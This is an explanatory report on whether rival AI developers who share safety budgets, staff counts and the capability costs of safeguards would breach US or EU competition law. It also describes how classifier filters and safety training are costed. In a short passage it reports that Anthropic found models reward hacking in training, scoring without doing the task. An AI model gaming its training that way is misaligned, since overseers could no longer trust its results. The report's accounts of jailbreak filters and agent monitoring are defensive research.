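# Safety spending, staffing and the capability costs of safeguards as cost information shared between rival AI developers

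## Why competition law is wary of rivals sharing costs

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A developer's safety spending is the money and computing power it uses for work meant to keep its models safe and secure, such as testing a model before release or building filters that block dangerous requests. Its safety headcount is the number of staff whose main job is this work. Safeguards can also have drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. For example, a filter can slow a model down or make it refuse harmless questions. A safeguard's capability cost is whatever it takes away in performance, speed, helpfulness or computing power.

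Rival developers might want to compare these figures. A safety team that knows what other companies spend can argue for a bigger budget, and a company that knows what a filter costs elsewhere can tell whether its own is badly built. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

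Cost figures are also useful to a cartel, a group of rivals who secretly agree not to compete. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) therefore limits what rivals may tell one another. An information exchange occurs when business information passes between competitors, directly or through a third party. Information is competitively sensitive if it is non-public and would let a rival predict or influence a firm's conduct in the market.

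Would two frontier developers break competition law if they met to talk about safety and told each other their safety budgets for next year? Suppose one plans to spend $300 million and the other $200 million (the figures are invented). They promise each other nothing, and each sets its own budget afterwards. The bigger spender now knows that it could cut its planned budget by a third and still match its rival. The smaller one might raise its budget out of embarrassment, or leave it alone because the gap was narrower than it had feared. Before the meeting, neither company knew how its budget compared with its rival's, and that uncertainty gave each a reason to spend more.

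### Agreement, and two ways of judging it

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890, makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". It applies only when separate firms have made an agreement that restrains trade unreasonably. A developer that reads a rival's published safety report and then trims its own safety budget has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply, even if every other developer does the same.

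Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and dividing up a market between sellers, as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without asking what harm they did or why the firms made them. They judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), wrote that a per se rule makes sense only where the likely harm, plus the cost of working out which cases are harmful, far exceeds any benefit that judges might find case by case.

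The last two words of that test matter for safety because benefits unrelated to competition may not count. One antitrust expert who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to any reading that would let agencies offset competitive harm with "non-competition benefits". In this expert's view, the Supreme Court had arguably ruled that out in its 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision, in which engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. Developers who want to justify exchanging cost figures therefore have a stronger case if they can show that the exchange made them compete better, for example by exposing waste, than if they can show only that it made the world safer.

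### Evidence of a cartel, or an offence in itself

An information exchange can matter in a lawsuit in two ways. The first is as evidence of some other agreement. Members of a cartel need data to settle on terms and to check that nobody is cheating, so a plaintiff who suspects a hidden deal will point to the data that changed hands. If both developers in the example spent exactly $200 million the next year, their meeting would help a plaintiff argue that they had secretly agreed on a ceiling, and that agreement would be the violation.

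Exchanging information can also violate section 1 by itself. On this theory, the agreement to exchange information is the agreement that section 1 requires, and the plaintiff need not prove any promise about prices or budgets. Courts apply the rule of reason to these claims, so the plaintiff has to show that the exchange itself weakened competition.

Plaintiffs often allege both price-fixing and unlawful information exchange. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a suit that Pepsi, Quaker Oats, Bimbo Bakeries and Frito-Lay filed in July 2026 against the big American sugar producers. The food companies allege that the producers fixed prices and unlawfully exchanged information through a market analyst, who they say had passed non-public price and supply data between refiners since 2019. If they fail to prove an agreement on prices, they can still try to win on the information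 exchange claim. No court has yet tested these allegations.

### The cases, from flooring to salaries

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the sharing of cost information between rivals as early as 1925, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. v. United States*. A trade association of hardwood flooring makers had calculated the average cost of its members' products and circulated the figures, along with past sale prices, stocks on hand and approximate freight costs. The government sued, citing earlier combinations in the same trade as proof of a guilty purpose. The Court found no evidence of a present agreement to affect commerce beyond the effects of the association's activities themselves. It held that members who "openly and fairly" gather and discuss such statistics do not break the law if they make no attempt to act together on prices or production.

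This is the most helpful precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to compare safety costs, because it means that a figure is not forbidden merely for being a cost. But the Court had ruled against other exchanges in the same years. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), it condemned a scheme for trading price information because the scheme's purpose was to raise prices, even though its only sanctions were financial interest and "business honor".

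*Container Corporation* came next in importance, and it is the decision that makes lawyers nervous. The defendants were 18 makers of cardboard boxes who together shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the competitor usually answered, expecting the same favour in return. They had no agreed price schedule. They exchanged prices only irregularly, since a company could often find the figure in its own records or get it from the customer.

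Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, held that this habit of asking and answering was enough to count as concerted action. He then explained why it hurt competition. Boxes made to the same specification are practically identical, so buyers choose on price. Buyers also order only what they need at the moment, so a lower price does not lead them to buy more. A seller who cuts its price can therefore gain only by taking business from rivals. If the rivals learn of the cut and match it, the seller has the same customers and earns less, so it has little reason to cut. Prices in the Southeast were falling throughout the period, but Douglas thought they would have fallen further without the exchanges, and he considered holding a price steady as unlawful as raising it.

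The justices disagreed over how much proof such a case needs. Justice Abe Fortas joined the majority but refused to treat the exchange as illegal per se. He relied on evidence that a company which had learned a rival's price usually quoted substantially the same one, and that exceptionally sharp price cuts followed in some periods when companies stopped exchanging prices. Marshall and two colleagues thought this evidence was insufficient. Marshall noted that a company could enter the box trade for $50,000 to $75,000 and that the number of makers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. He argued that newcomers seeking customers would undercut any arrangement to keep prices up. He wanted the government to prove that the exchange had either the purpose or the effect of restraining prices.

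Marshall and the majority disagreed mostly about the market. He accepted that in a market with very few sellers, detailed knowledge of each other's prices can let them avoid competing, but he did not think the box trade was such a market. His argument seems unlikely to help frontier developers much, because there are few of them and new competitors need far more than $75,000 to enter the market.

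*Container* left some doubt about the per se rule, because Douglas had written that interference with free-market pricing "is unlawful per se". The Court removed the doubt in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, which it decided on 29 June 1978 by seven votes to one, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co. et al*. The product was wallboard, and the market resembled the one for boxes. Quimbee's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* describes a few large manufacturers whose boards were essentially identical, so they competed mainly on price and delivery terms. The manufacturers had been phoning one another to check what each was offering particular customers, and the government prosecuted them criminally.

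Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion in United States v. United States Gypsum Co. (1978) is best known for requiring proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases, but lawyers also still cite its rule on exchanging information. Under that rule, exchanging prices is not illegal per se, because it does not always harm competition and can sometimes increase it. Judges should look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices are the most likely to harm competition.

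*Todd v. Exxon Corporation* (2001) is the case closest to the subject of safety costs, because it concerned the sharing of staff pay data. Exxon and 13 other companies, which made up 80 to 90% of the oil and petrochemical industry, used surveys and meetings to share salary data on their managerial, professional and technical employees. According to Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*, the consultancy Towers Perrin collected the figures, analysed them and sent them back. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued on behalf of her colleagues and argued that the exchange had held their pay down. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reinstated it and held that Todd had adequately alleged an unlawful information exchange.

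The ruling came before any trial, so it established that such a claim can succeed, not that Exxon had done wrong. It is still relevant to AI developers because the companies' use of a third party did not get the case dismissed, and because their survey made pay figures comparable even though jobs differed between companies. Lexplug's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* explains that the survey used jobs at Chevron as the benchmark and applied percentage "offsets" to jobs elsewhere that did not quite match. Developers who agreed on a common definition of a "safety researcher" would make their own figures comparable in much the same way, whatever their intentions.

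Courts have since applied the point about intermediaries to software. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived a suit against casino-hotels that had fed confidential pricing data into a shared program. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), that ruling and one from a different appeals court within the previous year both depended on one question of fact, whether the tool pools non-public information from competitors.

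### What judges look at

Judging by the cases, a few features make an information exchange more or less dangerous to competition, and most of them count against sharing the two developers' budgets.

Market structure adds to the concern, because a small number of sellers can watch each other more easily and high barriers to entry keep out the newcomers on whom Marshall relied. But AI models differ from one another far more than cardboard boxes do, which reduces the concern. A safety budget of $200 million may buy good protection at one company and poor protection at another, so the figure is a rough guide to what a rival's product will be like.

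Judges also ask what kind of information rivals share. Price is the most sensitive; Douglas called it "too critical, too sensitive a control" for even informal tampering. Costs are a step removed from price, but a firm that knows a rival's costs can estimate how low that rival can set its prices. Safety spending also affects how safe the product is, and safety is regarded as one of the things on which firms compete. Pay is a special case because a salary is both a cost to the employer and the price of the employee's work. Developers who told one another what they pay safety researchers would come very close to the facts of *Todd*. Sharing a total budget or headcount would be further from those facts, because neither discloses anyone's wage.

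Sharing plans is riskier than sharing old figures because plans show what a rival is about to do, while there is still time to adjust. The flooring makers circulated prices from past transactions, while the box makers gave each other their latest quotes. Lexplug's summary of *Todd* emphasizes "current, and future" salary information. Next year's budget is therefore among the riskier figures to share.

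The level of detail also matters. Douglas contrasted the box makers' exchange, which concerned identified customers, with the flooring association's average, which did not identify the parties to any sale. An average across eight developers would show each of them roughly where it stood, but not what any particular rival intended. With only two participants, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

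Whether the figures were already public also matters, because firms learn little by exchanging public information, and *Todd* concerned non-public data. But that rivals could have found some of the figures elsewhere is a weak defence. Box makers could often have learned the prices from customers, yet Douglas held that the essence of their arrangement was the commitment to supply them on request.

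None of these features decides a case alone, and a plaintiff under the rule of reason must still show that competition suffered. For safety budgets, evidence like Fortas's would be a record showing that the developers' spending became more similar after they began to meet and diverged again when the meetings lapsed. Such a record would take time to assemble. The two developers in the example have probably not committed an offence merely by talking, but they have created most of the conditions under which a court would let a lawsuit go forward.

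### The European version

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and *concerted practices* that have as their object or effect the restriction of competition. A concerted practice is coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. The category is meant for cases like the meeting of the two developers, where neither promised anything but each left less worried about competition from the other. The treaty allows an exception for cooperation that produces real gains, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it.

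American plaintiffs have to show that the exchange itself was an agreement, which the court in *Container* found in the companies' habit of answering each other's requests for prices. European enforcers have less to prove. In March 2026 the acting head of the European Commission's competition department said of pricing algorithms that the Commission could pursue collusion without demonstrating a formal agreement, and that concerted practices or information exchange would suffice, as Mayer Brown reports. His remarks concerned prices, but the Commission has already applied Article 101 to carmakers that held back on cleaning exhaust gases, so a European developer could not count on safety being treated differently.

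### American guidance since 2024

For more than two decades, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained to American companies how the two federal enforcers, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would analyze such arrangements. They also created "safety zones", conditions under which a collaboration could expect to go unchallenged. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They had also withdrawn policy statements on health care that protected certain kinds of information-sharing, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026).

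On 23 February 2026 the agencies, now under new leadership, opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. In the FTC's announcement, chairman Andrew Ferguson blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment" in the previous administration. The agencies asked, among other things, whether companies needed guidance on information and data sharing, and took comments until 24 April.

One of those comments came from the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia, who can bring their own antitrust suits. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that they want the rule of reason to remain the main test, oppose exceptions for particular industries and single out information-sharing for attention. They also worry about collaborations that leave sellers knowing more than buyers. A private exchange of safety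 budgets fits that description fairly well, since developers would know each other's spending and their customers would not.

The agencies have been slow to replace the collaboration guidelines, and no draft seems to have appeared by late November 2026. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) still described the agencies as revising them. Acting Assistant Attorney General Omeed Assefi, who launched the inquiry for the DOJ, left at the end of June, and the Senate had not confirmed a successor when Skadden published its survey on 24 November. The survey's account of the agencies' third quarter covers new merger review procedures but does not mention collaboration guidelines. A week before the survey, most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption for AI safety but thought that guidance from the agencies would help.

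Stanley Woodward, who has run the DOJ's antitrust division on an interim basis, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting and that none had requested one, although industry leaders were by then calling for an antitrust exemption. He also said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity for AI. An update would be of limited use for budgets, because the 2014 cybersecurity statement dealt with technical threat data and not with prices or costs, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out. The article also mentions the DOJ's business-review letters, in which the department says whether it would challenge a plan that a company has described to it. Such a letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like Roberta Todd.

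## What safety spending and staff numbers reveal

The $300 million and $200 million safety budgets that the two developers disclosed to each other may not have measured the same thing, though both developers assumed they did. Accountants have no standard definition of AI safety spending, so each company decides what to include in the total. A rival that doesn't know what the company included can easily draw the wrong conclusion, and a judge will have the same difficulty working out how much the rival learned.

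### What goes into the total

Most safety spending goes on research staff, computing power, outside testing, security, and the moderation and monitoring of models in use. Companies can reasonably disagree about what each category includes.

A count of safety researchers can miss much of a company's safety work. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked each company in a survey how many technical staff it had in teams that focus on technical safety research. It told companies to count only researchers and research engineers, in full-time equivalents (two people who each work half-time make one), and to count each person once, under their main team. This leaves out lawyers, policy staff, and product engineers who spend one day a week fixing safety problems. Fifty such engineers spend as much time on safety as ten full-time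 researchers but add nothing to the headcount.

Safety researchers need chips to run experiments and to test a new model before release. A company can price that computing power at what it would pay to rent the chips, at what its own data centres cost to run, or at the revenue it gave up by not selling the capacity to customers. All three methods are defensible, but their results can differ a lot.

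Outside testing is hard to price because developers don't always pay for it with money. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute it pays outside testers for their time. OpenAI said it gives testers free credits to use its models and does not regard these as a financial incentive. It also reported no financial ties with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or with the government institutes that test models in the United States and Britain. A developer could therefore report almost no spending on outside testing even if outsiders had tested its models extensively.

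Security belongs in the total if it protects the models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, lists preventing the theft or sabotage of its models alongside preventing their misuse. But the staff who protect a model usually protect customer records and payroll too, and an accounting software company would also need security staff.

Spending on moderation and monitoring covers the staff who review suspicious conversations and the computing power for filters that check requests. Developers also monitor the AI agents their own employees use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable reasoning models, working at maximum effort, reviews the full history of its internal coding agents. That must use a lot of computing power, which OpenAI could count as spending on safety, security or software development.

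Some spending that sounds like safety spending falls outside the definition. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus contains a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on economies and society. The work may be valuable, but it doesn't make Anthropic's models safer, and the sum equals the smaller developer's entire budget in the earlier example. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI how it would keep very advanced AI controllable, part of its answer was that its non-profit foundation would invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That money is the foundation's, and it is part of a wider commitment that also covers health.

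The hardest costs to classify are those of work that improves both safety and capability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how in April 2026 the company froze all changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking, in which a model scores without doing the task, to broken tasks. Closing a loophole that teaches a model to cheat makes the model safer, and fixing a broken task probably makes it more capable. Staff did both during the same freeze, so the expense is what accountants call a joint cost, and any way of dividing it between safety and capability is partly arbitrary.

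Anthropic also discarded three days of training in February after it saw signs of reward hacking in a model it was building. The computing power used in those three days was a safety cost, though few budgets would list it as one.

### How equal effort produces unequal figures

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, do the same safety work in a year and pay the same amount for it. Alder counts all of it as safety spending, while Birch treats security as an ordinary business expense and puts its moderators under customer support.

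| Cost in one year | What each really spends | Alder reports | Birch reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research staff (100 people) | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Computing power for research and testing | $90m | $90m | $90m |
| Outside testing | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Security staff (120 people) | $60m | $60m | – |
| Moderation and monitoring staff (80 people) | $40m | $40m | – |
| Computing power for filters | $50m | $50m | $50m |
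| **Total spending** | **$300m** | **$300m** | **$200m** |
| **Headcount** | **300** | **300** | **100** |

Neither company has lied, yet Alder seems to spend 50% more than Birch and to employ three times as many people. The gap is $100 million, as in the earlier example, where the bigger spender could cut its budget by a third and still match its rival. If Alder made that cut, it would spend a third less than Birch on the same work, because it had mistaken a difference in bookkeeping for a difference in effort.

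Birch could report a still lower figure without changing anything it does. If it also counted the filters as a cost of serving customers, it would report $150 million. If it then priced its research computing at what its own data centres cost to run, and that was half the market rent, the total would fall to $105 million.

A company that wants to look responsible can also inflate its total by relabeling existing work as safety work. A single total without a definition therefore supports few conclusions. A series of totals from one company under an unchanged definition is more useful, because the company's way of counting affects every year alike.

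### What developers have published

The best-known public figure was OpenAI's July 2023 promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI announced a team for this work, planned to use the computing power over four years, and expected many teams to contribute.

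The 20% figure in OpenAI's pledge is misleading on its own. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge then covered 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI's total use had grown to 500 units a year by 2025, the pledge would have amounted to 1% of that year's use.

The team never received even that much, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it got far less than the promised share when OpenAI allocated computing power, which it reassessed every quarter. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between allocations. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

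Kahn's sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the trouble started, but all of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. It disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. A later daily.dev summary of a New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of computing power but doesn't specify what total this is a share of.

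Anthropic gave its most concrete staffing figure on 31 August 2026, when it disclosed that it had already moved roughly 150 product engineers temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, as part of an effort that began in early April. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic also moved an undisclosed number of researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams paused most new features.

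A headcount can depend heavily on the day a company takes it. A count in May would have included those 150 engineers, if the company treated reliability and privacy as safety work, but a count in August would have left most of them out. A full-year average would have fallen in between. None of these counts would have included the delayed features, which may have cost Anthropic more than the engineers' salaries.

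The Future of Life Institute's survey is the nearest thing to a common standard for headcounts, but most companies did not complete it as asked. Five of the nine companies that the institute graded in July 2026 returned a survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its safety centre had "10+" people and worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. xAI returned no survey, and the institute's index reports no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. The question covered staff, not spending, so even full answers would not have revealed any company's budget.

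A company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can face lawsuits, but even an accurate prospectus may not show how much the company spends on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American law requires before a public sale of shares, became public on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports from it that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue. That total doesn't separate safety research from training models or answering customers. If Anthropic reclassified 1% of it as safety, its reported safety spending for the half-year would rise by about $90 million, which is as much as Alder and Birch each spend on research computing in a year.

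The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can be expensive, but it would lower the computing bill for the period, so a rival who judged Anthropic's caution by its spending would wrongly infer that the company had become less cautious.

Companies also slant what they disclose to suit the reader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound to investors like a normal company. A developer answering a safety survey has an incentive to exaggerate that willingness. A rival that compared one company's prospectus with another's survey answers would be comparing what each company wanted a different audience to believe. Clubic reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in the summer and then postponed its listing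 to 2027, so it has no public prospectus to compare.

### What a rival can predict from each figure

These numbers matter to competition only to the extent that they help a rival predict what the developer will charge, when it will release a model and how well it will protect that model. Last year's total safety spending is the least useful for this, because the money has already been spent and the total combines very different kinds of work. A rival would learn from it roughly how seriously the company took safety, which it could often have guessed from the company's publications.

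Current headcount is a little better. Companies need time to recruit specialists, so a large team this year usually means a large team next year. But staffing can change quickly, as when Anthropic moved 150 engineers in a matter of months. Headcount can also overstate what a team can do. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people but too few chips to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

Rivals can learn more about a developer's future work from its hiring plans. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026 to prevent the misuse of its models for purposes such as nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud. A competitor could infer from this where Anthropic expected trouble, and perhaps what it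 thought its next models would be able to do. But once the news is public, Anthropic reveals little by mentioning it at a meeting. Sharing an unpublished plan for the following year, with the number of posts in each team, would reveal more.

Next year's budget predicts conduct even better, provided that the company keeps to it. OpenAI's experience suggests that the chips allocated for the coming quarter determine what work gets done, and that annual or four-year figures are only hopes. A developer that was told its rival's quarterly allocation would know fairly well what the rival's safety teams could do for the next three months. The rival also couldn't change much in that time in response to anything it learned in return.

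The most revealing figure is the split by project. If Alder learned that Birch was cutting its work on filters for biological weapons requests and doubling its work on cyberattacks, it would know what to expect of Birch's next product. Alder could also estimate the launch date. Developers concentrate outside testing in the weeks before a launch, and two of those the Future of Life Institute surveyed chose "more than two weeks" as the longest continuous access that any outside tester had received before release. If Birch's testing costs rose suddenly, Alder could therefore infer that a new model was perhaps a month away.

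Timing changes these grades. If Anthropic had told OpenAI in April 2026 that it was pausing most new product features, OpenAI would have known it had a few months to win customers with new features. By the time Anthropic published this at the end of August, most of the teams could already return to their normal work, so the information was mostly out of date.

Safety spending includes both fixed costs and costs that grow with use, and a rival can learn more about prices from the second kind. Research and pre-release testing cost the same whether a million people or a hundred million use the model, while filters and monitoring add a cost to every request. If Alder spends $50 million a year on filters and answers 100 billion requests, filtering costs 0.05 cents per request, or 5% of revenue at an average price of one cent. That helps a competitor decide how far it can undercut Alder, since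 a company that sells below its cost per request loses more with every sale. Fixed costs reveal much less about price, because Alder has to pay them however much it sells.

Costs that rise with use also make total safety spending harder to interpret. If Alder's traffic doubled, its filters would cost $100 million and its safety spending would rise from $300 million to $350 million, without anyone at the company deciding anything about safety. A growing developer could hide a cut this way. Alder could halve its research staff, saving $25 million, and still report $300 million if a 50% rise in traffic added $25 million to the cost of its filters.

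Rivals can also use per-request figures to work out output. A rival that knew Alder's total filtering bill and its cost per request could divide the first by the second to get the 100 billion requests. Cartel members monitor one another's sales to catch cheating, so developers who wanted only to compare the efficiency of their filters would be sharing information that a cartel could use.

### Pay and hiring

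The discussion so far has covered how these figures affect competition for customers, but they can affect competition for staff differently. Customers may use a low safety headcount to judge how safe a model is, while for a safety researcher looking for work it means fewer jobs.

A developer that shares both its safety staff budget and its headcount can disclose pay, even though neither figure does so alone. If Alder discloses that it has 100 safety researchers and spends $50 million on them, its rivals can work out that the average researcher costs it $500,000. For a team as small as Superalignment was at the end, such an average comes close to revealing individual pay. Developers who want to compare staffing without sharing pay should therefore avoid giving both figures for the same group of people.

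Knowing a rival's average pay helps an employer avoid offering more than it needs to, which is the harm Roberta Todd alleged against Exxon. Sharing hiring plans can have a similar effect, even without pay figures. If Birch tells Alder privately that it will hire no safety researchers next year, Alder knows its own researchers have one fewer place to go and can offer them smaller rises. The researchers don't know this, so they can't adjust their demands or start looking elsewhere sooner. A public job advertisement does far less damage to their bargaining position because they and the rival can see it at the same time.

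Departures also give competitors information. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman, after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team. Any competitor could start making offers to the people on that list. Public news of discontent tends to increase competition for staff, whereas a private exchange between employers who would prefer not to bid against each other tends to reduce it.

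A safety researcher choosing between employers may care about computing power as much as salary. Leike complained, in posts that Kahn quotes, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". If developers told one another how much computing power each researcher gets, they would be sharing a term of employment as well as a safety figure, and each could stop competing to offer more.

How much harm an exchange of pay data could do depends on who else hires the same workers. The companies in *Todd* made up most of their industry. Frontier developers might employ a similar share of specialists in making very advanced AI systems controllable, though universities and non-profits hire them too. Security engineers can also work for banks, cloud providers or governments, so sharing their pay would probably affect wages less than sharing the pay of alignment researchers (those who work on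 making models behave as their developers intend), even though many developers would count both groups in the same safety headcount.

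## How the capability cost of a safeguard is measured

Budgets and headcounts measure what a developer puts into safety, but not the capability cost of its safeguards, which can be larger. That cost includes wrongly refused requests, slower answers and extra computing power. Safety training may also lower a model's scores on maths or science tests, and safety checks can delay a launch. A developer may give up a training method that would make its model more capable but harder to supervise.

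AI researchers have long called much of this the alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, divides it into three parts. A performance tax is the performance a model loses compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and paid human feedback used to align the model, and a time-to-deployment tax is the wait before it is fit for release. A safety budget mostly covers development taxes. Capability cost includes the other two, plus the computing power that a safeguard uses each time a customer sends a request. Leike cares about the tax because companies in a highly competitive market can't accept a large one.

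The capability cost of a safeguard is the difference in capability between versions of a model with and without it. A percentage therefore means little unless readers know which versions the researchers compared.

### Filters that check every conversation

The best-documented case is a filter that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. One reads the user's request. The other reads the main model's answer as it is being written and cuts it off if it turns harmful. The team trained both on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. The version whose costs they measured guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons, using classifiers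 built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's rules from 86% to under 5%.

To measure wrongly refused requests, the team compared refusals with and without the filter on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Treating those 19 as a simple random count puts the true rise somewhere between about 0.2 and 0.55 points, a wide range because there were so few cases. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher might be refused more often than the average user.

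The refusal rate depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses, which is the classifier score at which the filter steps in. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within limits they had set on wrong refusals. Their earlier prototype, designed mainly for protection, refused so often that they called it impractical. The refusal rate also depends on which topics are forbidden. When they applied their improved method to the prototype's rules instead of the chemical-weapons rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

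Their other headline figure is an estimated 23.7% increase in computing power for inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. The team took a random sample of Claude.ai traffic, applied an estimated cost to each token (a word or piece of a word) that the main model and the classifiers would process, and assumed that engineers would run the classifiers efficiently. The alternatives they tested, which prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself to act as the filter, cost more to run and refused more requests.

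Sharma and colleagues thought these costs were low enough for practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same two figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and they set out to lower its costs.

Most of the saving came from not running a compute-heavy classifier on every conversation. Suppose a full check by the larger classifier uses one unit of compute. In the team's two-step version, a classifier using about a third as much compute read everything and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so the average was 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units per conversation. The final version replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to calculations that the main model makes anyway while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute. In an illustration using Google's open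 Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving the team reports for this step.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
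|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-step version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The size of both the saving and the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The team's headline saving of 40 times compares the final version with an intermediate design that scored 150. Against the older pair that Anthropic wanted to replace, the saving is about 29 times. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points of 2025. But the older pair in the 2026 comparison refused only 0.073%, and measured against that the drop is about a third. Neither comparison is wrong, because the two older systems protected different models with different thresholds. The last step, which produced the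 eightfold saving, also raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

The 0.05% comes from a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began on 1 December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the share of queries wrongly refused was at most 0.05%.

Anthropic puts the computing cost of the final system at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a different model from the one used for the refusal figure. The choice of model matters because a separate classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it protects, so it adds a smaller percentage to the cost of an expensive model than to that of a cheap one. A company could therefore choose the more flattering comparison without stating anything false.

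### Training that lowers test scores

A filter leaves the main model as it was. Safety training changes the model itself, so researchers look for its cost in test scores. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models (models that write out long chains of thought before they answer), puts the idea in a formula. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

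Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

When Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the "safety tax". When Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax.

The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals followed a short, fixed line of thought in one version of the experiment and long reasoning in another. The team then tested each model's accuracy on three sets of maths and science questions and measured how often it answered harmfully when given 1,000 harmful questions.

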